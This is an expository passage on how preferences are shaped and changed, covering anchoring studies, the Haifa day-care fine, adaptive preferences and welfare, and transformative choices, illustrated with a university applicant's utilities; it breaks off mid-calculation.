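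Students may have taken the number as a hint about what the product was worth. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which students could judge for themselves. After hearing 30 seconds of it, 132 students said how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of listening and pricing, though both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

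In another experiment, students heard three different noises, each with a suggested payment. The payments rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half of the students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the others. By the third noise, all the students had seen the same three figures, so the order should not have mattered if they were treating the figures as information. But those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and those who had started at 10 asked for 45.

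The numbers may have affected only how students converted annoyance into money. When Ariely and colleagues asked another group to rank the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the arbitrary number, which psychologists call an anchor, made no difference. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. Ariely offered to read poetry to his students, first asking some whether they would pay to listen and others whether they would listen for a fee. The first group went on to offer money and the second to demand it.

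Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The students asked for 25.2 cents after the high anchor and 19.6 cents after the low one. This 29 per cent difference was about half the original one and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). Both studies had capped answers above a dollar, and when the replication removed the cap, the difference disappeared.

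Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in a blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), that the new experiment was too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the Italian students' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them, and the results were compatible with a sizeable effect. Simonsohn repeats the social security number study in his class every year and finds the effect, and other researchers have found it with real purchases. The effect on the prices of ordinary goods is therefore fairly well established. Its size is uncertain for the noises, which matter most for the claim that people lack preferences even about things they know well.

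An anchor could change the advice decision theory gives the applicant. In 1989, Eric Johnson and David Schkade found that an anchor, an arbitrary number people see first, could shift the sum of money they considered as good as a lottery. Suppose somebody first asks the applicant whether she would give up staying at home for a 0.6 chance of a place, and as a result she settles on 0.45 as her point of indifference instead of one third. On the scale from −10 to 20, staying at home now has a utility of −10 + 0.45 × 30 = 3.5. Applying is still worth 2, so she should stay at home.

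### The order in which reasons come to mind

Query theory, which Johnson proposed with Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan in 2007, is one explanation of how a question can produce a preference. To value something, people ask themselves questions, such as what is good about owning it and what is bad, and answer them one at a time. They think of more reasons in answer to the first question than to later ones, partly because the first answers make later ones harder to think of.

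The theory was designed to explain why people usually want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. According to the theory, sellers think first of reasons for keeping the object, and buyers think first of reasons for keeping their money. Researchers tested this by asking people to list their thoughts and scoring the order from 1 (all thoughts favourable to the object came first) to −1 (all unfavourable thoughts came first). Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to consider the two sets of reasons in the reverse of their usual order, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. This is better evidence than the lists, since people might think of reasons to suit a price they have already chosen.

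In Dietrich and List's terms, the order of the questions determines which properties are salient. Query theory thus supplies some of the psychology that their model leaves out, at least for prices. It applies best to unfamiliar things. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, report that most researchers take the middle position that consumers construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product and develop more stable ones with experience. Few people apply to university more than once or twice, so most applicants have little experience of making that choice.

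### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio. He let each student choose one of two products to keep, and then asked her to rate the eight again. On average, ratings of the chosen product rose and ratings of the rejected one fell, especially when the student had first rated the two similarly. Brehm took this as support for the theory of cognitive dissonance. On this theory, people are uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up and the bad points of what they took, and they change their opinions to reduce the discomfort.

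In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a student rates the toaster and the radio at 5 each, but her ratings are always one point too high or too low. Each product's true value to her is then equally likely to be 4 or 6. She chooses the one she likes better, or picks at random if she likes them equally. The chosen product is worth 6 unless both are worth 4, so its average value is ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 4 = 5.5, while the rejected product's is 4.5. If her second ratings are right on average, the chosen product will be rated one point higher on average because she tended to choose the one she already liked better, even though she likes both products as much as before.

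Chen and Risen had some people give both ratings before they chose. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which could not have caused the movement. So Brehm's method exaggerates the effect of choosing, though a choice might still have some effect. Keise Izuma and colleagues compared the two orders in the same year and found that ratings moved further apart when the choice came between the two ratings.

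Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan avoided the problem in another way. They asked people to choose between two holiday destinations whose names supposedly flashed up too quickly to read. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols, so the choices could not reflect existing preferences between the destinations. People still gave a higher rating to the place they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had chosen for them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman covered studies that avoided Chen and Risen's problem and found that choosing does change ratings. These experiments mostly involve minor goods that people value about equally, and a change in rating may be too small to change a person's next choice.

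### A fine that increased lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. When a parent was late, a teacher had to wait. After counting late pickups for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly selected centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine lasted twelve weeks, and the researchers kept counting until four weeks after it ended.

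Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8.0 late pickups a week each. The average rose to 16.4 while the fine was in force, and was 18.7 after it ended. The four centres without a fine averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 in the same periods.

An economist with a standard model would have expected fewer. Suppose that each shekel added to the cost of being late prevents 0.4 late pickups a week, so that a centre has

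L = 20 − 0.4c

late pickups, where c is the cost to a parent of one late arrival, counting guilt as well as money. Suppose also that parents originally feel as bad about being late as they would about losing 30 shekels. L is then 8. If the economist treats the guilt as a fixed preference, the fine raises c to 40 and L should fall to 4. When the fine ends, it should return to 8.

If the fine removes the guilt, however, c falls to 10, and after the fine it falls to 0.

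| | Late pickups observed | Forecast with guilt fixed | Forecast with guilt gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8.0 | 8 | 8 |
| During the fine | 16.4 | 4 | 16 |
| After the fine | 18.7 | 8 | 20 |

These figures were chosen to fit the first two periods, so the good match in the last column proves little. They show that the economist can be right about how parents respond to costs and still get the direction of the change wrong, because the fine altered the guilt she had held constant. Better data from before the fine would not have helped her, since the guilt had never varied.

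Gneezy and Rustichini describe this explanation in terms of social norms. Parents had thought of the waiting teacher as generous and tried not to take advantage of her. Once the fine put a price on her waiting, they bought as much of it as they liked. But this doesn't explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. Another of their experiments gives the explanation some support. They paid students 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test, and students offered a further tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing more.

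### Whether the fine changed tastes or beliefs

Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation in which nobody's tastes change. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents had to guess what a manager might do about it. Some managers would expel a child, and others would only charge a fine. Parents who didn't know which kind of manager they had were careful about being late. They learned from the fine that she was the mild kind, and they still knew this after she withdrew it.

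The same arithmetic fits this explanation. Suppose a parent thinks that each late arrival carries a 1 per cent chance of expulsion, which would be as bad as losing 3,000 shekels. Being late then has an expected cost of 30 shekels. Once there is a fine, he believes that nothing worse will happen, so the cost falls to 10, and then to 0 when the fine ends. Every number in the last column of the table stays the same, although his preferences never change. An economist who follows Stigler and Becker in keeping tastes fixed would prefer this version, and it explains the last four weeks without assuming an extra norm.

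A third possibility is that, once the fine had made lateness common, parents kept coming late because each expected others to be late too. If the teacher already has to stay for one late parent, a second adds almost nothing to her burden.

Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot distinguish between the information and norm explanations, but other data could. Researchers could introduce a fine at centres whose contracts already state the worst that can happen to a late parent. Parents would then learn nothing new about punishment from the fine, so lateness should fall if information was the cause and rise if the fine removes guilt. At other centres, researchers could promise parents that nobody will ever punish lateness, without mentioning money. Lateness should then increase if parents had been punctual because they feared expulsion, but not if they had been punctual out of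 consideration. Researchers could also check whether parents become less considerate towards teachers in matters the fine doesn't affect, such as whether they apologise or offer help. Parents who have merely learned that the manager is mild would have no reason to change in this way.

None of the later studies has run these tests. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, examined a fine for late pickups at 32 municipal centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The result fits both explanations, because the consultation and justification might have preserved the guilt, and the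 threat of exclusion might have preserved the fear. Lateness was also much rarer before the fine than in Haifa, at about 0.6 per cent of pickups compared with nearly 5 per cent.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*) described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. In the initial results, respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not change. Follow-up questions about contracts and social pressure were meant to separate possible explanations for an increase in lateness, but respondents predicted no increase. People may be poor at predicting how a fine would make them feel. The safest conclusion is that a small fine can increase the behaviour it punishes, but nobody yet knows how often this happens.

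### Markets, rules and upbringing

The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that effects like these are widespread, because markets and other institutions influence what people come to want as well as what they can get. People use institutions to judge what sort of situation they are in. Institutions can also replace people's own reasons for doing something with a payment, and they affect which habits bring success and therefore which habits others copy. They also change how children grow up, for instance whether they learn mainly from their parents or from schools and strangers.

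In later work with Sandra Polanía-Reyes, Bowles distinguished two ways an incentive can affect preferences. It may act as a cue that brings out preferences a person already has for that kind of situation, much as a change in salience does in Dietrich and List's model. A Swiss study by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee may be an example. About half of the residents they asked were willing to have a nuclear waste site nearby, but only about a quarter were when the offer included compensation. The incentive may instead affect what people learn to want over time. A cue should stop working once it is removed, whereas learned preferences should persist. The high rate of lateness after the fine ended therefore suggests learning, if the fine changed preferences at all, although four weeks is a short time to judge by.

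Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used the four-decade division of Germany as a natural experiment in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007). They analysed a large German household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private forces should be responsible for people's financial security in situations such as unemployment, illness and old age. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for differences in income and other circumstances. The gap narrowed between the two surveys, and at that rate they expected it to disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

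Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the two populations already differed before the division, although the comparison assumes they were alike. Before the Second World War, the future East had a larger working class and more support for left-wing parties. About a fifth of its population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were probably less fond of the state than those who stayed. Some of the gap that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln measured must therefore be older than communism or due to migration. The gap's rapid shrinking after reunification is better evidence that living under a system affects what people want from it, because neither earlier differences nor migration would make it shrink so quickly.

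It is less clear that East Germans' fundamental preferences changed. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also found that East Germans were more inclined to think that social conditions determine how well people do in life. An East German who believes this may want the state to support the unemployed because she thinks they are not to blame, while a West German who cares about them just as much may think they could find work. Her preference would then be derived. Decades of communism would have changed her beliefs about why people are poor, but not how much she cares about them.

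## Satisfied preferences and welfare when preferences have adapted

If upbringing and institutions shape what people want, they also affect how often people get what they want. This matters to anyone who thinks that satisfying a person's preferences makes her better off. Expected utility theory does not imply this. When the applicant gets a place, her score of 20 means only that the world is as she most preferred it. To conclude that she is better off, we must also assume that whatever satisfies her preferences is good for her.

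Economists rely on this premise when they judge a policy by what people would choose or pay for. Some philosophers go further and hold that only preference satisfaction is valuable in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few of them apply this to every preference, and self-sacrifice shows why. Suppose the applicant knowingly gives up her place so that her sister can study. She preferred to do this, so the premise implies that it was best for her and that she sacrificed nothing. Chris Heathwood discusses this objection in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011). One response is to count only her preferences about her own life, but changes in those preferences can also cause problems.

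### Gaining 15 without getting anything

Suppose the university rejects the applicant. A year later the wasted effort no longer matters to her, and she lives as she would have if she had never applied. She used to give that life a utility of 0 and now gives it 15, although her job, friends and home are the same. A university place would have raised her utility by 20. By this measure, a government with too few places could do three quarters as much for rejected applicants by persuading them not to want to study as by giving them places, probably at much lower cost.

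But her score may not really have risen. On the scale from −10 to 20, a utility of 15 for staying at home means that she would now give it up for the standard gamble only if her chance of a place were at least five sixths, since 5/6 × 20 + 1/6 × (−10) = 15. Before the rejection, a chance of one third was enough. This calculation assumes that a place is still worth 20 to her. We could equally well leave the utility of staying at home at 0 and lower the utility of a place to 2. She would still be indifferent at a chance of five sixths, because 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × (−10) = 0.

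| | Before | After, if a place stays at 20 | After, if home stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and a place | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| No effort, no place | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Effort and no place | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The last two columns represent the same preferences, so they imply the same choices. But she has gained 15 in the middle column and nothing in the last, where the only change is that the life she missed has lost value. Her preferences don't determine how the zero and unit of one year's scale relate to those of the next, so comparing her with her earlier self is as hard as comparing two people.

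A common scale has to come from somewhere else, and happiness is one candidate. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) point out in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that happiness would let us say an addict is worse off than someone who isn't addicted, although the two want different things. The philosopher Krister Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that which of two lives is better for a person depends on how she feels about each while leading it, not on which she prefers. On his view, we would have to compare how strongly the applicant favours her life at home now with how strongly she favoured it a year ago, and the standard gamble doesn't measure that.

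### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), used the fable of the fox to ask why we should judge social arrangements by what people want when the arrangements may have shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects never to reach them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping him away. Yet if only satisfied wants matter, keeping him away does him no harm. Elster called a preference that has adjusted to what a person can get an adaptive preference.

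Elster's question belongs to what he called the broad theory of rationality. Mongin (1991) explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that the thin theory starts from given preferences and a set of feasible options, while the broad theory also covers whether the preferences and beliefs are themselves rational.

Elster contrasted adaptation, which happens without a person's awareness, with deliberate character planning. Suppose the applicant's interest in chemistry fades after the rejection because it hurts to want what she can't have. She doesn't notice the change, and if asked, she would say that laboratories never suited her. Alternatively, she may decide that years of regret would be a waste, take up work that is open to her, and train herself to enjoy it, as a Stoic might. She could end up at 15 either way, but Elster thought her preference was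 suspect only in the first case.

He expected that adaptation would tend to make people devalue what is out of reach, often too much, while a person who plans her character could try to value what she has more highly. In the table, adaptation would correspond to the last column and character planning to the middle one. Since both columns represent the same preferences, nobody could tell from her choices which process had occurred.

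Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. A person who has lived in both the country and a city, and prefers the city, would probably still prefer it if she had to move back to the country. But an adapted preference should reverse when the options change. He suggested that necessity cannot have shaped a want if the person is free both to act on it and not to. If the applicant was offered a place and still chose to stay at home, her preference would pass this test. Without an offer, it can't pass, but this doesn't show that it has adapted.

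### People who have learned to expect little

In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen wrote that people who have gone without necessities all their lives, such as beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives, may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems realistic. He also cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen did not think the widows were healthier. But the survey asked about health, not preferences, and a widow who wrongly thinks her health is normal may want to be healthy as much as anyone else does.

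In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished, and they did not complain until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions. They then demanded water, electricity and visits from a health worker. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the programme seems to have made them worse off until the water arrived, because it gave them unsatisfied preferences.

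A defender of the preference theory could answer that the women had always preferred health to illness, and that the programme told them how to get it. Their demand for clean water would then be a derived preference that changed when their beliefs did. This answer works less well for another woman Nussbaum met, Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for many years. She knew that the men earned more, but accepted it as something she couldn't change. It is hard to know whether someone in her position has stopped wanting equal pay, because a woman who could lose her job by complaining may keep quiet and still want it.

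### What dialysis patients feel and what they want

Mood is easier to measure than a preference that people may be hiding. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied 49 people with kidney failure who spent about three hours on dialysis three times a week. They compared each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, usually once in every 90 minutes, and asked them to rate their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

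| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimated mood if never ill | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in mood between the dialysis patients and healthy people was small and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.16). Healthy people expected to be unhappy on dialysis, but the patients were mostly in a good mood. The patients were wrong too, since they thought they would have been happier without the disease than healthy people actually were.

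Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined gave similar ratings on a questionnaire. Riis and colleagues doubted that "very pleasant" means less to someone who is used to being ill, but could not rule it out. They also had not measured the patients' moods before the illness. With so few participants, the results are compatible with a true difference of about 0.3, which would still be much smaller than healthy people expected.

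The study doesn't show that the patients' preferences had adapted, because nobody asked what they would give up to be healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel report earlier research in which many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys. In another study, patients with a colostomy imagined having 120 months to live and said how many they would trade for normal bowel function. The median answer was 18. If they valued every month equally, a month with a colostomy was worth 102/120, or 0.85, of a healthy one. Their moods were nevertheless similar to other people's.

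A mood-based measure of welfare would record almost no loss for these patients, while a preference-based measure would record a large one. Preferences might be the wrong guide, because patients overestimate how happy good health would make them. In an experiment Loewenstein and Ubel describe, participants thought about how their feelings had faded after good and bad events in their own lives. The exercise had made people in an earlier study rate life with a disability more highly, but it had no significant effect on how much life participants would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about more than their moods, including what they are able to do. However, the questions were hypothetical, and the exercise may not have corrected all of the participants' mistakes about adaptation.

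### Would the preference survive full information?

Many defenders of the preference theory count only the preferences a person would have if she knew more. The economist John Harsanyi counted those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a suitable state of mind. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Richard Arneson also took into account how hard it is to change what a person wants. If the applicant could recover her love of chemistry only through years of misery, that would affect which preferences counted as rational for her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, rejects such theories but sees the appeal of making a person's good depend on something in herself.

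Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows that the required information grows quickly. A person who wants a strong drug needs to know its long-term effects. To choose between two films, she also needs to know how each would affect her, which she may learn only by watching them. To compare whole lives, she would apparently have to experience them all. By then she may be too different from her actual self to be a useful guide. Even if an uneducated labourer would love difficult mathematical problems once he had learned mathematics, it doesn't follow that they would be good for him now.

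The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want her actual self to want. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. An advisor might wish her actual self ill, and Shemmer points out that we can't just require the advisor to be benevolent. Benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

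Norlin (1995), in a review, sets out two further objections from Rosati. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her advisor must have empathy to understand fully how this feels to them. But if the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her. Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. Anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference for either.

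Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about his paper, distinguishes two ways an advisor might experience every life. If she remembers each life as she lives the next, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers a hundred lives, for example, can't find out what it is like to leave home for the first time. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her judgement of a given life may change from one life to the next, and we would need some way to combine these judgements.

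These objections are most damaging to theories that require complete information. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept a theory that required only what a person can know. The forum post argues that a theory could allow an advisor some mistakes. The applicant is comparing university with a job, and she can learn a lot about both without living every possible life.

The philosopher David Enoch, whom the post quotes, asks why we should idealise preferences. If the correct time were whatever a watch showed, we would have no reason to check its batteries. Likewise, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, it isn't clear why her wants need correcting. One answer is that a person with false beliefs may not want what she would actually get, as when someone wants a drug because she wrongly thinks it is harmless.

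That answer justifies correcting false beliefs, but an adapted preference need not depend on any. If the applicant stayed at home because she believed that all graduates were miserable, learning the facts would correct her mistake. But if she has simply lost her taste for chemistry, she may know everything about the course and still value staying at home at 15. How she lost it is irrelevant under an informed-preference theory, which considers only what she would want with more knowledge. Nobody can observe those informed preferences directly. She can discover some of them by visiting the university, but an official who had to guess might well attribute his own preferences to her.

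### Looking at how the preference arose

We could instead refuse to count preferences with the wrong kind of history. Ben Colburn, for example, argues that preferences are defective if they result from covert influences, which work only when the person is unaware of them. This would exclude the preference that the applicant acquired without realizing it, but not the one she deliberately cultivated.

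The obvious reply is that all preferences have causes, many of which people don't notice. The applicant who has loved chemistry since childhood may do so because of a charming teacher or an early success she has forgotten. If we excluded every preference with an unnoticed cause, we might have to exclude hers. Colburn could answer that she would still love chemistry if she learned about the teacher, whereas adaptation depends on its cause staying hidden. But some people know that they stopped wanting something because they couldn't have it, and are glad they stopped. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences.

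Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and would judge them by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The applicant could learn why she lost interest in chemistry and then decide whether she minded. This has the advantage of leaving the decision to her, but her standards may have adapted too. A woman who has learned to eat less so that the men can eat more may also have learned to approve of this. Bruckner accepts that not just any reflection will do and that requiring full information would be too much, so his test needs a standard of reflection between these extremes.

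In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey argues that if typical adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. Suppose a monk from a rich family and a labourer who has never had enough food both want only one small meal a day. If we think that both are badly off, we are objecting to hunger, whatever the origin of their preferences. If we are concerned only about the labourer, the reason may be that he never had a choice.

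A condition on a preference's history requires more information about origins than any other remedy. We would have to know what caused the preference and whether the person would have formed it with other options available. She may be unable to tell us, since we are assuming she didn't notice her preference adapting, so someone else would have to judge. The best test would often be to offer her the missing option and see whether she takes it.

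### Counting what people could have

The economist Robert Sugden would measure people's opportunities rather than how well their preferences are satisfied. In a 2004 article and in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argued that economists can't rely on people having coherent preferences to satisfy, given the results of experiments such as those on preference reversals. By his measure, a set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and something further, whatever she chooses or comes to want. The applicant therefore has more opportunity if she can choose between university and home than if she has no offer and can only stay home. Her change of heart doesn't add any options, so it doesn't increase her opportunity.

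Sugden's criterion for a whole economy is, roughly, that people should be able to make any trade that they and their trading partners are willing to make. He proved that competitive markets satisfy this criterion even when people's preferences are incoherent. They satisfy it no matter how unequally wealth is distributed at the start, so meeting the criterion would not by itself secure clean water for a village that couldn't pay for it.

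We can apply this measure without knowing where a preference came from or judging whether it is a good one, but we have to decide what counts as an option. The applicant whose parents never let her imagine anything but university could have stayed at home, in the sense that nobody would have stopped her. If an option has to be something a person can seriously consider, her upbringing matters after all. Sets of options are also hard to compare when neither contains the other. If one applicant can choose between home and chemistry, and another between home and law, counting the options makes their sets equal, even if neither applicant could bear to study law. We could rank the sets by how much each applicant wants the best option in hers, but we would then be relying again on preferences that may have adapted.

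Sen avoids this by asking about particular opportunities, which he calls capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and take part in social life. A rich person who is fasting may eat as little as a poor person who is starving, but the rich person is able to eat. Capabilities could also explain why dialysis patients would give up years of life even though they are in a good mood, since the illness limits what they can do. But someone has to choose which capabilities count. Nussbaum drew up a list, while Sen preferred to leave it to public discussion.

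In his lecture *The Status of Well-Being*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that people would not generally evaluate their own lives by Sen's capabilities or by John Rawls's primary goods, which include income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect. He thinks these measures reflect ideas about what people owe to one another. The applicant might therefore have a fair claim to another chance at a place, even if taking it would not make her better off.

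## Choosing when the choice will change the preferences

Suppose the applicant gets her second chance, and the university offers her a place. By now she would slightly rather stay at home. On a new scale, she gives studying a utility of 4 and not studying a utility of 6. But she expects that studying would change her, and that as a graduate she would give studying a utility of 9. If she declines, her preferences will stay as they are.

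| | Her utility now | Utility for the person she would become |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 4 | 9 |
| Do not study | 6 | 6 |

She should decline if she judges the options by her present preferences, but accept if she judges each option by the preferences it would produce. Expected utility theory doesn't settle which preferences she should use, because it takes one utility function as given, and here her choice determines which function she will have.

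She could also compromise. If she gives her present self a weight of w and her later self the rest, studying is worth

4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w,

and not studying is worth 6 whatever w is. She should then accept only if w is below 0.6.

All this assumes that both selves measure utility on the same scale, which their preferences alone cannot guarantee. If a unit on the graduate's scale were worth half as much as a unit on the applicant's, the graduate's 9 would count as 4.5, and the applicant should decline no matter how little weight she gave her present self.

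People often defend a choice of this kind by saying that they will be glad they made it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a woman with a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one, yet that seems a poor reason not to wait. In another example, a woman is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the novel wouldn't meet them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and wish she had.

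### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The applicant's 9 is a forecast of how she would feel about a life she has never led. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices nobody can make such a forecast. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way, as when she first tastes a durian fruit. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both, and her examples include having a first child and going to war.

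Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines Dracula offering the reader a single chance to become a vampire. Dracula's followers all recommend it, but they already have the preferences of vampires. Such a change can be for better or worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous. The change can also be gradual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, love can transform people little by little, even though having coffee with a new acquaintance is not itself transformative.

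Paul starts from the premise that people usually value an outcome by imagining themselves living through it. They cannot do this for a transformative outcome, and Paul thinks statistics about other people are too coarse to show what it would be like for a particular person. The applicant may know what graduates earn, but she doesn't know what studying would be like for her, and that could be good or bad enough to outweigh the salary. So she cannot assign a utility to studying, and without one she cannot calculate an expected utility.

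Paul thinks people can still choose rationally if they consider the value of discovering what an experience is like, which she calls its revelatory value. On this view, the applicant should ask how much she wants to discover what life as a graduate is like, whether or not she would enjoy it. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson object that Paul has set aside every value except how an outcome feels to the person living it, and the value of discovery doesn't seem to be of that kind. Curiosity is also a weak reason for doing something that might make a person miserable for years.

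In a 2015 reply to Paul, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argued that someone can know how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. A person who has never tasted durian can learn from friends with similar tastes that she would hate it. Graduates who were once like the applicant could likewise tell her how much they value having studied. Their preferences have changed, as the vampires' have, but that doesn't matter if she wants to know what her later self would think. Their testimony can support the 9 in the table, but it doesn't show that she should act on that number.

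Mathony and Messerli compared how accurately people predict their happiness after transformative events and after ordinary ones, and found no systematic difference. That counts against Paul's claim that transformative choices are special, though people make large mistakes in both kinds of prediction.

Pettigrew's reply is to treat the unknown utility as one more thing to be uncertain about. Suppose that 60 per cent of graduates like the applicant come to value studying at 13 and the other 40 per cent at 3. The outcome "she studies and values it at 13" has a utility of 13 for her later self, whether or not she can imagine it now. The average is

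0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 9,

which is the figure in the table. Paul answers that a choice made from statistics is not authentic, because the person hasn't based it on her own grasp of the life she is choosing. Yoaav Isaacs makes a more technical objection, that averaging the utilities of different graduates requires a common scale for different people.

The applicant might not need the missing number. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed in 2018 that she should give each consideration a weight and see whether the ones she can judge settle the choice. Suppose that how studying feels has a weight of 0.25, and that everything else favours accepting by 0.55 to 0.20. Even if the experience counted entirely against studying, declining would reach only 0.45. When Reuter and Messerli asked people about choices such as having a child, most gave the experience so little weight that they could decide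 without knowing what it would be like. Chituc, Paul and Crockett replied in 2021 that people may give it little weight just because they find it hard to evaluate.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Even with a reliable forecast, the applicant has to decide whether to follow her present preferences or her future ones. Isaacs thinks this is easy, since expected utility theory requires her to use the probabilities and utilities she has now. Her present utilities can still reflect concern for the future. Pettigrew imagines a man whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety, for an extra £50 this month. He would love it now but probably won't then. If he already cares about what he will enjoy at ninety, his present preferences weigh against the trip, and adding his later preferences would count them twice. But some people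 oppose what they expect to want later. Another man in Pettigrew's book can sign a binding promise to give part of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want his children to have it.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested in 2006 that people facing such choices should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. The applicant may not want to study but may want to be someone who does. But this higher-order preference can change too. If the applicant would later regret having become a graduate, the same problem arises for the higher-order preference.

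An older idea is to consider the whole of a life. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acted so as to coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires as well as possible. Pettigrew's proposal is a precise version of this. He treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times, and gives the group the utility function

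U(outcome) = Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(outcome),

where Uᵢ is the utility function of self i and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. She then chooses the act with the highest expected utility by this function, using her present probabilities. Pettigrew averages the utilities but not the probabilities because all her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present probabilities already take account of what she knows about the others. Her selves have no such common aim in what they value, so each could complain if she used only her present utilities.

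The past can decide the matter. Suppose the applicant once loved chemistry, and that she then gave studying 8 and not studying 2. Let the weights be 0.1 for this past self, 0.6 for the present one and 0.3 for the later one. Then

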